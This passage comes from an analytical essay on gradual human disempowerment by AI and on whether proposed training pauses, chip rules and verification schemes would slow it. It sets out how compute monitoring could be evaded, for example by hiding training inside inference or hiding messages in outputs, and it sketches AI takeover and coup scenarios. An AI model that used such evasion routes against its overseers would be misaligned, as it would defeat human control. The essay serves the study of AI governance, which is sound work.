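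The disagreement is partly about the nature of morality. Duvenaud thinks people decide what is good, and that apparent moral progress is partly an illusion, because people judge the past by its distance from their own values. On that view, a future that evolves away from present values will mostly look worse to people today. But if moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, more capable minds might discover some that humans have missed. Duvenaud answers that beings selected for growth would have no particular reason to care about moral truths even if they found them.

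One of Krueger's own analogies also makes human control look less obviously worth preserving. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, he compares AI to a button that pays $1 million each time someone presses it, but with a 1% chance of destroying the world. If 100 people each press it once, the world has about a 37% chance of surviving. A commenter who shares most of Krueger's worries pointed out that if AI systems pressed such buttons, everyone would call it a safety problem and try to take away their power. Perhaps people's readiness to press the button is what needs fixing.

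For someone who is unsure, the strongest consideration is probably that people who are still in charge can hand over power later, but people who have lost it may never get it back. This favours delay, but it doesn't show that Barnett is wrong. If he is right, a long delay also has a downside, because it prevents the existence of AI systems whose lives he thinks could be worth living.

### How capable would the machines have to be?

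Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes senses in which humanity could lose power and concludes that the most radical would require AI to become extremely powerful. He thinks the arguments that AI will become that powerful are speculative. If he is right, a halt could prevent the worst outcomes by keeping AI below that level, but it may not be urgent while AI remains far from it.

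Machines could push people out of most jobs before they can do everything better, though. Economists point out that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at every task, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well, so there will always be some wage at which it pays to hire a person. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the cost of dealing with people could cancel the gain. He notes that companies don't hire 12-year-olds, even ones who would work for a dollar an hour, although the law also forbids it. Suppose a loan officer adds $30 of value a day, but the bank spends $40 a day checking the officer's work and waiting for it. The bank is better off without the officer even at a wage of zero.

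Krueger describes a kind of disempowerment that doesn't depend on advanced AI, which makes his own case for a halt harder to defend. In the same post he describes how organisations replace judgement with scripts and measurable targets, leaving employees less room to decide things. He was worried about this before 2012, when he first heard of the methods behind modern AI, and he notes that it can happen "even with stupid AI". He adds that one could argue advertising, corporate media and money in politics are already disempowering people. If disempowerment comes from practices like these, stopping the training of frontier models would not remove its cause.

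A critic commenting on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* makes the related point that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold much of the power, and that so far this has little to do with AI. Krueger replied that this seemed wrong about the last couple of years. But the more he attributes today's loss of influence to existing AI, the less he can expect a ban on better AI to help.

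Krueger can resolve this difficulty by distinguishing how the process starts from how it ends. Scripts and targets may start it, and existing models may speed it up, but total and permanent disempowerment still seems to require machines that can replace people in nearly every role. If so, the argument supports a limit on capability more directly than an immediate stop. Krueger would answer that nobody knows where to set the limit. He told Mattila that he expected superhuman AI within about four years, and superhuman robots within another four years or less. Someone who expected either to take until the 2050s could share all his fears about how the process ends and still think a halt premature.

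### Why would competition defeat limits on use but spare a halt?

Krueger calls the competitive pressure "adopt or die". He told Mattila that shareholders might one day sue a company for letting a human make its business decisions. He argued that people and countries that held back would lose power to those that adopted AI. The adopters would grow richer and leave their AI to decide how to spend the money. Mattila objected that many poor or isolated countries have failed to adopt useful technology for decades and have kept their sovereignty. Krueger replied that other states do violate it to some extent, and that AI would make the weak easier to exploit.

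He also doubts that people will refuse AI just because they don't trust it. One entry in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* compares AI to the film policeman who is out of control but too good to fire. The bank may suspect that its model has undiscovered faults and still use it because a rival's model approves loans in a minute. Trustworthy models would win in the market if they cost no more than others, but at present nobody can guarantee that a model is trustworthy, however much a buyer pays.

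All this explains why voluntary restraint may fail, but it is less clear that legal limits would fail too. A banking regulator can demand to know who approved a loan without monitoring every computer in the country. Such limits can be useful even if they are only stopgaps, as the paper describes them. Krueger's worry about surveillance is more convincing where people can hide what they do, such as when an officer signs whatever the model suggests.

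A halt also has to survive competition, because a company or country that kept training while others stopped would gain an advantage. The argument therefore has to explain why governments could enforce a rule on training when they couldn't enforce one on loans. Krueger points to the small number of places that make advanced chips or house large data centres. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, agrees that the supply chain for AI chips gives governments considerable leverage. But finished models run on such chips too, so controlling the chips could also help enforce limits on large-scale use. The contrast between training and use is therefore less sharp than the argument suggests.

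Carlsmith also questions the common assumption that countries are bound to race. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is going to build it anyway, the first country has a reason to get there first. But if the risk falls to 10% when both go slowly, a country whose rival is holding back would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by racing, and may well prefer to hold back too. Each side then does what it expects the other to do, which makes agreement easier than in a prisoner's dilemma.

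His example depends on a catastrophe that would also hit whoever caused it, which is mostly not true of gradual disempowerment. A bank gains by dismissing its loan officers even if a rival keeps its own, and one bank's decision hardly changes humanity's prospects. A country that automated everything, by contrast, would endanger its own citizens' influence even if no other country did the same, so its citizens have a reason to hold back. Its leaders may not, if they expect to remain in charge of a richer and stronger state. An agreement to halt is therefore probably harder to sustain when governments fear only a slow loss of influence than when they also fear sudden extinction.

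Enforcing a halt could also take power away from ordinary people. Mattila argues that controls on AI would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business. This should trouble anyone who fears states that no longer need their citizens. Carlsmith, who is mainly concerned with sudden loss of control, thinks other risks probably strengthen the overall case for restraint, but he is unsure whether some kinds of restraint would reduce or increase the risk of concentrated power.

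One commenter on Krueger's post has drawn a more radical conclusion. He used to judge policies by whether they slowed the race, and now judges them by whether they spread power out. He wants more people to have advanced AI, so he no longer minds when people break a model's safeguards or steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone else, who sees the same problem in human nature, replied that power spread out at first would not stay that way. He or she proposed a long pause in building advanced AI, during which people would make enough moral and philosophical progress to stop abusing power.

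### Does waiting make it harder to stop?

Krueger claims that waiting weakens the power to stop, but the changes behind this claim don't all affect a halt in the same way. Richer AI companies can lobby harder against a halt, and there are more chips and data centres to find and shut down. Society's growing dependence on AI, however, mainly makes it harder to take existing AI away. A bank that no longer employs anyone who can assess a loan will resist losing its model. It has less reason to resist a law that only stops it from getting a better one, especially if the law binds its rivals too. Dependence is therefore a stronger obstacle to removing data centres and chips, as Krueger wants, than to a training pause that leaves the bank's model running.

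The bank might still oppose a training pause if it had come to count on regular improvements. A government might oppose one if its tax revenue depended on the growth of AI companies. The slow loss of human influence could make a halt less likely through such interests, even if everyone remained free to vote for it.

Governments also need the will to stop, which may grow as AI becomes more visible. Amodei and Altman did not join the 2023 call for a pause, but they supported pacing in September 2026, after AI had spread and AI companies had grown for three more years. Pacing falls well short of a halt, and they gave reasons other than gradual disempowerment. Still, their support counts against the idea that the chance of stopping falls a little every day. The chance may rise as people become alarmed and fall once those people have lost their leverage, though nobody can say when that would happen.

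Models whose weights anyone can download also make waiting more dangerous. Krueger expects an openly available version of each kind of AI he worries about within roughly a year of the original, unless governments prevent that kind from existing or spreading. After that, no regulator could recall every copy. A country that waited five years before stopping would have five more years of models in permanent circulation, even if it had lost none of its power over chips. This seems a better argument for stopping early than the claim that governments are already becoming too weak to act.

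### Would a slow process leave time to react?

The critic on the Alignment Forum expected that a slow process would let people deal with problems as they appear, with AI's help. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it and change its goals, would solve exactly this kind of problem.

The reply is that people need influence to react, and they would be losing it. Duvenaud expects AI to improve people's ability to coordinate but also to strengthen the competition that pushes them aside, and he asks whether human influence will last long enough to shape the result. He also doubts that everyone will get equally good help from AI. A government has little reason to let citizens use an AI system that could organise an effective protest against it, so it may keep the full version for itself and give the public a restricted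 one.

Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is gradual disempowerment for a while, perhaps until AI runs much of the military, followed by a coup or some other rapid seizure of power. People would have time to react only while the danger looked mild. This strengthens the case for acting early, but it also means that part of the harm would come from a sudden event, which the argument from gradual disempowerment was not supposed to depend on.

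*Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* explains why superintelligent AI might not solve the problem afterwards. If developers had fixed its values permanently, any mistake in them would be permanent too. If it were corrigible, whoever controlled it first could use it to take over the world. One commenter suggested an AI that would refuse to help with a power grab but would let a legitimate process with many participants change its values. The author replied that nobody knows how to build that. The commenter favours pausing or slowing down anyway.

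The slow pace therefore helps if people use the early years to protect their position, but it may do harm if they take it as a reason to wait. But they could protect their position through stronger unions, courts that can overrule automated decisions, or limits on what governments may automate, so the need to act early doesn't by itself mean that people should stop training models.

### Stopping now or preparing to stop

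Carlsmith thinks the case is strongest for "building the brakes", which means making sure that governments and companies can restrain AI development if they get stronger evidence that they need to. A commenter on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* would also prepare for a pause or slowdown because of problems like gradual disempowerment, but would begin it once AI could greatly speed up work on those problems. He would also take more care than most pause supporters to prevent it from concentrating power.

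Krueger thinks such plans require too much foresight. They work only if people know roughly where the point of no return is, act before reaching it, and make sure in the meantime that nobody removes the means of pausing. He doubts that any of these conditions will be met. The commenter's plan has a further difficulty, because AI that can greatly speed up research on these problems may also be able to replace many of the people whose bargaining power the pause is meant to preserve.

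Waiting for wages to fall could delay a halt too long, even though economists can track wages and political scientists can track how governments respond to voters, signs that a sudden takeover might not provide. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, wages may rise for years before they collapse. A government that promised to halt training when wages started to fall could see no reason to act during those years, and by the time wages fell, the workers who might have forced it to keep the promise would already be losing their leverage.

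## What would the proposed halts stop, and what would they leave running?

A government that didn't want to wait for wages to fall could choose from several designs for a halt, most of them published between November 2025 and October 2026. These were mostly meant to address dangers other than gradual disempowerment. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to prepare ways to pace AI research done by AI. They feared that AI would repeatedly build better AI, too fast for anyone to keep up. Someone worried about the regional bank would want to know whether each design would let the bank keep its model, whether the bank would get a better one, and whether its loan officers would ever make the decisions again.

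### A cap on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prevent superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that a chip performs. Developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit.

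A cap on computation becomes less effective if algorithms keep improving. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the limit today would fit within it in a little over two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce this ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

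The bank would keep its model, because the draft lets people keep using current AI. The draft also makes exceptions for AI built for one safe application, such as self-driving cars, so it would not protect taxi drivers. A small model used only to assess credit might also qualify for an exception.

Scher and colleagues say that a halt would also be an effective tool against mass unemployment, and that people who don't fear misaligned AI might support it for reasons like this. A halt would protect jobs that only a better model could do, but it wouldn't help a loan officer whose job a current model can do.

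### Rules on how AI companies use their computers

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, has proposed measures that the United States could take alone. The simplest one in its *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing capacity on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group considers this a stopgap because companies could still generate training data in advance for later use, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. More efficient inference would not give the bank a better model, but it could make each loan decision cheaper.

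A more lasting version instead sets minimum shares of computation for other uses. Companies might have to use at least 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for developing better models. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used this work to improve its models would fund it alone but share the benefit with its rivals. The AI Futures Project still expects some spillover, worth about another 5%, so companies would in effect be developing new models with about a tenth of their computation.

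Another option restricts which models may help with AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would limit delegation, but only inside AI companies. Customers would probably get each new model before its developers could use it for research, which the group considers an advantage because society would have more time to respond. The bank could hand its lending to a new model while the company that built the model still had to do research with an older one.

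The group thinks a cap on risk would be the best option if governments could run it competently. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that estimate to stay below 1% a month. Assessors could in principle include gradual disempowerment. But gradual disempowerment would come from decisions by thousands of firms over many years, and it's hard to see how anyone could work out how much of it one developer had caused in a given month. The group's worked example gives numbers only for AI takeover.

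### A slower climb

The same group's international plan, called Plan A, slows development for about a decade. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its writers recommend but do not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, the two governments take control of the supply of new chips, trace about 98.5% of the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side may inspect. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, development pauses while those AI systems work on alignment.

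80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes a scenario in which businesses use AI throughout and everyone in the world gets access to the new models. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The rest live on a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

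This is very close to relative disempowerment, except that the writers present it as a success. Kokotajlo lists job loss among the five big problems with superintelligence, partly because governments would have less reason to care about citizens they no longer needed. His remedies are the dividend, published research and many competing AI companies in different countries. But relying on the dividend is an example of the shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. The scenario can't show that the state would keep paying, because its writers assume that the American government makes only good choices.

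Plan A includes some limits on how AI is used. Countries confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor, and they trade permits for computation so that no economy more than doubles in a year. These rules are meant to prevent an arms race and dangerous inventions, and they still allow firms to replace their staff with AI. Around 2040, if people are certain that AI systems are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to run day-to-day policy.

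Amodei's pacing proposal is milder and much less specific, and he says it does not amount to a halt. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes three steps: independent safety reviewers inside AI companies, shared standards among democracies, and eventually a global agreement.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count rules that delay the release of finished models as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. For a customer such as a bank, though, a six-month delay in release has much the same effect as a six-month delay in training. A release delay could therefore be the better tool against gradual disempowerment outside AI companies, although it would do little for people who fear runaway AI self-improvement inside them.

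### Rules on chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, UC Berkeley statistician William Fithian and philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Training repeatedly changes a model's weights, which requires operations that inference-only chips would restrict. Some of these chips could have the weights of one approved model built into their circuits. As the new chips replaced the old ones, frontier training would stop for perhaps ten years.

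This design could make existing AI more attractive to use. Three members of the group wrote in Mint that chips built for a single model already exist but don't make much economic sense, because a better model soon comes along. A pause would remove that drawback, so the bank could buy hardware for its present model without worrying that a rival would have a much better one next year. The three members also offer continued inference as an economic benefit countries could keep during the pause.

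Krueger would go furthest, because he wants governments to remove the large AI data centres and advanced chips altogether. If governments only stopped chip production, existing chips would run until they wore out, and the bank could keep using its model for years. If they also closed the data centres, the bank would have to use a small model that its own computers could run, or hire loan officers again.

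A bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would freeze AI computing capacity in the United States at its present level by outlawing new construction, and would also ban related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Washington Free Beacon opinion piece that opposes the freeze. One of the politicians' reasons is the loss of hundreds of millions of jobs. Existing data centres would keep running, but as demand grew, inference would become scarce and firms might have to choose which work to automate. The freeze would therefore limit delegation to AI by making it more expensive, but it would set no rule about whether people or AI systems decide on loans.

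The proposed halts differ greatly in how they would affect chips and training, but much less in their effect on delegation to AI.

| Proposal | Chips | Training | Deployment | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Production continues; larger clusters move to monitored sites | None above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed from 10²² | Current models stay in use | No limit |
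| All computation to customers (AI Futures Project) | No limit | Frontier training stops for a time | All capacity serves customers | No limit |
| Floors of 70% and 25% (AI Futures Project) | No limit | Continues on about 5% of capacity | At least 70% of capacity serves customers | No limit |
| Older models for AI research (AI Futures Project) | No limit | Continues, more slowly | Customers may get new models first | Limit inside AI research only |
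| Cap on risk (AI Futures Project) | No limit | Continues while estimated risk stays low | Companies may have to withdraw risky models | Limit only where it raises estimated risk |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | Nearly all move to audited sites | Rising ceiling, then a pause in the mid-2030s | Worldwide access | Special zones for AI-driven growth; otherwise few limits |
| Hardwired pause (Nautilus) | Inference-only chips replace the rest | Frontier training stops for about ten years | Approved models stay in use | No limit |
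| Krueger's proposal | Production stops; advanced chips go | Impossible at scale | Large hosted models end | Falls back to what small models can do |
| Amodei's pacing | Stricter export limits | Continues, more slowly | Risk assessment before release | Possible limits inside AI research |

### What could inspectors see?

Chips are the easiest thing to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and governments could close any plant whose production inspectors couldn't track. Nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such plants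 are too large and complex.

Existing chips take more work to find, but their purchase leaves records. Fithian notes that a business that buys $10 million of computers will tell the tax authorities, since it would otherwise lose a large deduction. Under the MIRI draft, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. A bank could therefore run a modest model on its own premises without any inspector knowing what the model did.

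Krueger's proposal needs little beyond this kind of counting, because inspectors would only have to confirm that the factories and data centres had closed. Any proposal that stops training but keeps chips running needs a way to distinguish training from other uses of the chips.

One method is to rerun a sample of the work. Devices record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors pick some records at random, run the declared model on the same inputs and check whether the outputs match. If they do, the chips were doing the inference the company declared. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a system, in which the checking happens on computers with no outside connection so that neither side learns the other's secrets.

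Someone could evade such checks by mixing a little training in with a lot of honest inference. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, inspectors would have to do one of three things to be confident that the checks slowed training substantially: account for more than 95% of all computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden messages in the outputs. Its author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of these.

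Fithian's estimate that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra helps explain the 95% figure. A cheat who could hide only 5% of a fleet that size would have 5,000 chips and would need about seven to ten years for the same run. Better algorithms would shorten that time, as would hiding 5% of a larger fleet. Still, inspectors don't have to catch every small violation to stop someone from overtaking the frontier.

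The hardwired pause is meant to avoid most of this checking, because inspectors who trusted a chip's design would not have to watch what it did. But designing and making new hardware usually takes years, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a warning that new AI chips take even longer to replace old ones. Until then, governments would have to register the training-capable chips and monitor them by the methods above, which Fithian concedes are still in development.

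Another possibility is to limit how fast chips can communicate, so that nobody can combine enough of them for a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that this limit is becoming less effective as developers learn to train across distant sites. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though these are far smaller than frontier models.

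Auditors and whistleblowers can reveal violations that hardware monitoring misses. The AI Futures Project relies on both, with the auditors working inside AI companies, because a company could meet a 70% floor on paper while a friendly customer used the computation to produce training data and sent that data back to the company. The group would have companies agree not to buy such data or train on their customers' data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also doubts that totals, such as the share of computation spent on training, could expose covert development. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the companies and read messages and work logs, and argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for better technology.

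The MIRI system could in principle check that data centres ran only approved models and did not run them for forbidden purposes, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists uses at inference time among the things one party might prove to another. If a law forbade models to approve loans, inspectors who read a sample of requests would notice a bank that asked its model to accept or reject each applicant. But the bank could instead ask for a score from 0 to 100 and lend automatically to everyone above 70. Its requests would look the same as those of a bank where an experienced officer considered every score. The inspectors would not visit the bank, and the data centre has no record of who decided or how long they had to think about it.

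### Why do the designers leave use alone?

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reassures readers that slowing AI would not mean losing ChatGPT. People could use today's models exactly as before, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Fist, Khan and colleagues go further in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and ideally to speed it up. If pacing becomes necessary, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. For Kulveit and colleagues, that shift could reduce one danger while adding to another, the gradual disempowerment of people as AI replaces them.

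Continued use may also help an agreement survive. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what rival states could do if they didn't trust any way of monitoring chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but losing the economic benefits of inference would make restraint much more expensive. Perhaps no government would sign or keep a halt that also protected loan officers.

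Kokotajlo has two further reasons. He thinks customers should have privacy when they talk to a chatbot, so Plan A opens up the data centres that train models but not the ones that serve the public. He also wants AI to spread widely because he fears that a few companies or officials will otherwise have abilities nobody else has. He says it would be much better if AI companies automated various other jobs first and their own last. Wide use makes it harder for one company to dominate but, as Mowshowitz replied to Cowen, it also intensifies the competition to delegate to AI.

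Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a system that could do catastrophic harm simply by running. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and controls on inference would be more invasive. This reasoning depends on no such system existing yet. Someone who thinks existing models could deprive people of their influence, once enough firms and governments had adopted them, would have to conclude from the same reasoning that controls on inference are already due. It seems more likely that a complete loss of influence would require better models. In that case, the MIRI draft could prevent the loss for as long as it held, while the bank went on delegating whatever its present model could do.

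## Would a training pause slow the loss of influence?

A training pause acts directly only on the speed of AI progress, so the regional bank could keep delegating work to its current model until that model was doing everything it can. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the speed of AI progress and the speed of its spread through the economy as separate reasons that job forecasts disagree so sharply. Anthropic's economists also separate the two, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and think the next year or two could reveal how fast both are moving.

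### A simple model with invented numbers

Let A be the share of all tasks that existing AI could do, and D the share that people have delegated to it. The adoption gap is then A − D. Suppose that people close this gap at a constant rate k:

dD/dt = k(A − D)

All the numbers are invented for illustration. A starts at 50%, D at 10%, and k is 0.2 a year. With no measure in place, A rises by ten points a year and reaches 100% after five years. A training pause, assumed to last all ten years, holds A at 50%. Limits on use halve k, for example by requiring a person to approve certain decisions. Nobody has measured A or D in this sense, since adoption surveys mostly count the firms or people that use AI, not the tasks they have handed over.

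| Measure | k | A | D after 1 year | D after 5 years | D after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | Rises to 100% | 18.2% | 53.7% | 83.0% |
| Pause | 0.2 | Stays at 50% | 17.3% | 35.3% | 44.6% |
| Pause, with freed chips speeding up adoption | 0.3 | Stays at 50% | 20.4% | 41.1% | 48.0% |
| Limits on use, no pause | 0.1 | Rises to 100% | 14.3% | 36.4% | 61.4% |
| Pause and limits on use | 0.1 | Stays at 50% | 13.8% | 25.7% | 35.3% |

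In the row for an ordinary pause, the gap starts at 40 points and shrinks each year to e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of its previous size. D is 50% minus the gap, so it reaches 17.3% after one year (a gap of 32.7 points), 35.3% after five years (14.7 points) and 44.6% after ten (5.4 points). With no measure, A also moves, and D is 10t + 10e^(−0.2t) per cent for the first five years. After that, the remaining gap to 100% shrinks at the same rate as before.

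### Why a pause does little at first

The pause lowers D by only 0.9 points after one year, but by 18 points after five years and 38 after ten. The early effect is small because people delegate to close a gap, and that gap is 40 points on the first day with or without a pause. Better models would widen the gap, but they take time to arrive, and people then take more time to adopt them.

This is the adoption gap argument against a training pause, and advocates of slowing down sometimes provide evidence for it. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reassures listeners that we have "barely scratched the surface" of what today's models could do for science, medicine and the economy. That means people could hand over a great deal of influence without any new model, which would alarm someone worried about gradual disempowerment.

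Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, from November 2025, gives a rough estimate of how much models of that generation could raise productivity. Anthropic's model Claude reviewed a sample of conversations and estimated that the tasks in them would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that using Claude cut that time by about 80%. Extrapolating to the whole economy, Anthropic estimated that such models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade. That would roughly double the recent growth rate and leave American workers nearly 20% more productive at the end of the decade than they would otherwise have been.

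The estimate doesn't account for how quickly firms adopt AI or for time people spend on the task outside the conversation, such as checking the answer. Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*, a post by a company that sells AI services, reports that Anthropic later cut the figure to about 1.0 points to allow for tasks that the model gets wrong. Anthropic also has an interest in a high number. A loan officer who works faster with AI may still make every decision, so productivity can rise much more than influence falls.

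In this model, a pause lowers D by the same amount whether the adoption gap starts wide or narrow. Whether D starts at 10% or 40%, it is 0.9 points lower after one year of a pause than it would have been without one, and 38 points lower after ten. This is because the pause removes the extra tasks that better models would have made possible, and the starting gap doesn't affect how quickly people would have delegated those. The gap does affect how much delegation continues during the pause. In the first year, people delegate another 7.3 points of tasks if D starts at 10%, but only 1.8 if it starts at 40%.

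Slow adoption would reduce what a pause can achieve within a decade. McKinsey, the consultancy, points out that a new technology has often taken decades to deliver its full benefits. Electric motors brought large productivity gains only after factory owners had redesigned their buildings around them. If k were 0.05, D would reach 41% after ten years with no measure and 26% with a pause. The pause would then prevent 15 percentage points of delegation instead of 38, but people would also lose much less influence without one.

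### Freed chips, limits on use and a slower climb

AI companies would have spare computing capacity during a pause. The AI Futures Project says the clearest way to earn money from it would be to run existing models for customers. Its proposal to move all capacity to customers would also require this. If cheaper and more plentiful inference raised k from 0.2 to 0.3, D would be higher for about two and a half years than with no measure at all, though never by much more than two points. But people who supported a pause to protect workers would see firms automating faster than before, perhaps until after the politicians who voted for it had left office.

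A pause could also slow adoption by weakening investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold increase in computing capacity all at once, and would probably expand it about tenfold at a time, checking the returns before each step. A company barred from training a better model would have a weaker case for the next step, so it might cancel data centres that would also have served customers. A pause may therefore speed up adoption at first, because existing chips would become available immediately, and slow it years later, when the cancelled capacity would have been in use.

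Limits on use act sooner than a pause. After a year they have lowered D by about four points, more than four times as much as the pause has, and they keep D lower than the pause does for roughly four and a half years. But AI keeps improving under these limits, and after ten years D is 61% and still climbing towards 100%. The best argument for a pause is that it caps D at 50% however eager people are to delegate. When a government adopts both measures, D reaches only 35% after ten years.

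A government could also let A rise slowly. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes spreading as much progress as AI made in 2025 over five to ten years, partly because nobody would have to judge when to start or stop. In the model, A would rise by one or two points a year instead of ten. D would be between 50% and 56% after ten years, so pacing would achieve most of what a complete pause would. But it would not set a ceiling, and D would keep rising after that.

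### How early would a pause have to come?

D counts tasks, and people can lose half of their tasks without losing half of their influence. Suppose the bank's model does half of the work on every loan application, so D is 50%. The bank needs fewer loan officers, but it can't approve a loan without one, so those who remain could stop all lending by going on strike. If the model instead handled half of the applications from start to finish, D would still be 50%, but a strike would stop only the remaining applications.

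Infante's *When will AI transform the economy?* describes a similar jump with self-driving cars. A car that still needs a safety monitor on board saves its owner little. Once the monitor is no longer needed, a fleet can run 24 hours a day with hardly any labour. People may still help remotely, but at the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, each remote worker watched 15 to 20 cars. Those few workers could in theory halt the fleet, but the company could replace them far more easily than it could replace a driver for every car.

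People's influence may therefore hold up well while AI still depends on them, and then fall quickly. This favours an early pause. Suppose people lose their influence for good once D passes 60%. Without any intervention, this happens after 5.7 years. A pause that starts now prevents it, because D never gets past 50%. A pause that starts in two years, when AI could already do 70% of tasks, only delays it until year nine.

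But suppose that people lose their influence once D passes 40%. With no measure, this happens after three and a half years. A pause that starts now delays it to almost seven years but doesn't prevent it, because existing AI could push D above 40%. So the strength of the ceiling argument depends on whether today's models are already capable enough for institutions to stop needing people.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to locate a point of this kind for human skill. They keep AI capability fixed in each simulation, much as a training pause would. In their model, H is people's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is again the share that people delegate:

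dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

People learn by practising the tasks they still do themselves, at a rate set by α, and forget how to do the tasks they delegate, at a rate set by β. The small constant ε represents the ability to relearn a skill from almost nothing. People delegate more when AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. Their skill then falls, which gives them more reason to delegate.

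In simulations by Park and colleagues, people keep more than 80% of full skill as long as AI capability is below 0.80 of an expert's. At 0.85 they keep 59%, at 0.90 they keep 16%, and at 0.95 less than 5%. Taking the AI away after such a collapse helps very little, because people with almost no skill left relearn extremely slowly.

If this were right, a pause in late 2026 would come more than three years too late. Park and colleagues put AI capability in March 2023 at 0.86, the average of GPT-4's results on four tests, including the American bar exam and a medical licensing exam. Later models score higher. But a lawyer's job requires much more than passing a bar exam, so these scores probably exaggerate how close AI is to replacing experts. The evidence for the equations is also weak. In each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose a forgetting rate that reproduced a single observed decline,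 which almost any model could be made to fit. They also fitted the equations to 15 countries' results in the PISA school mathematics tests, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, although many other things changed in those countries' schools over the same period.

The individual studies they cite are more persuasive than the threshold. After 12 weeks of working with AI, 19 experienced endoscopists had a 21% lower detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they had to work without it. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did 17% worse than others in exams without it, while students who got only hints did no worse. Frontier models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so these losses didn't depend on further training.

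*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) shows mathematically how such a loss could go unnoticed. Someone who is worse than the AI at a task gets better results by delegating it, possibly for a long time, but learns less than they would have alone. After a certain point they do worse than if they had never had the AI, even though their results looked better at every earlier check.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and any realistic way of getting it back. A bank that delegates all its lending to an AI model but could hire and train new loan officers within a year doesn't meet that definition. If every bank has done this for 20 years and nobody remains who can teach the job, the situation comes much closer to meeting it. Both could happen during a training pause, because banks could keep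 using the models they already have.

### Can AI become more useful without frontier training?

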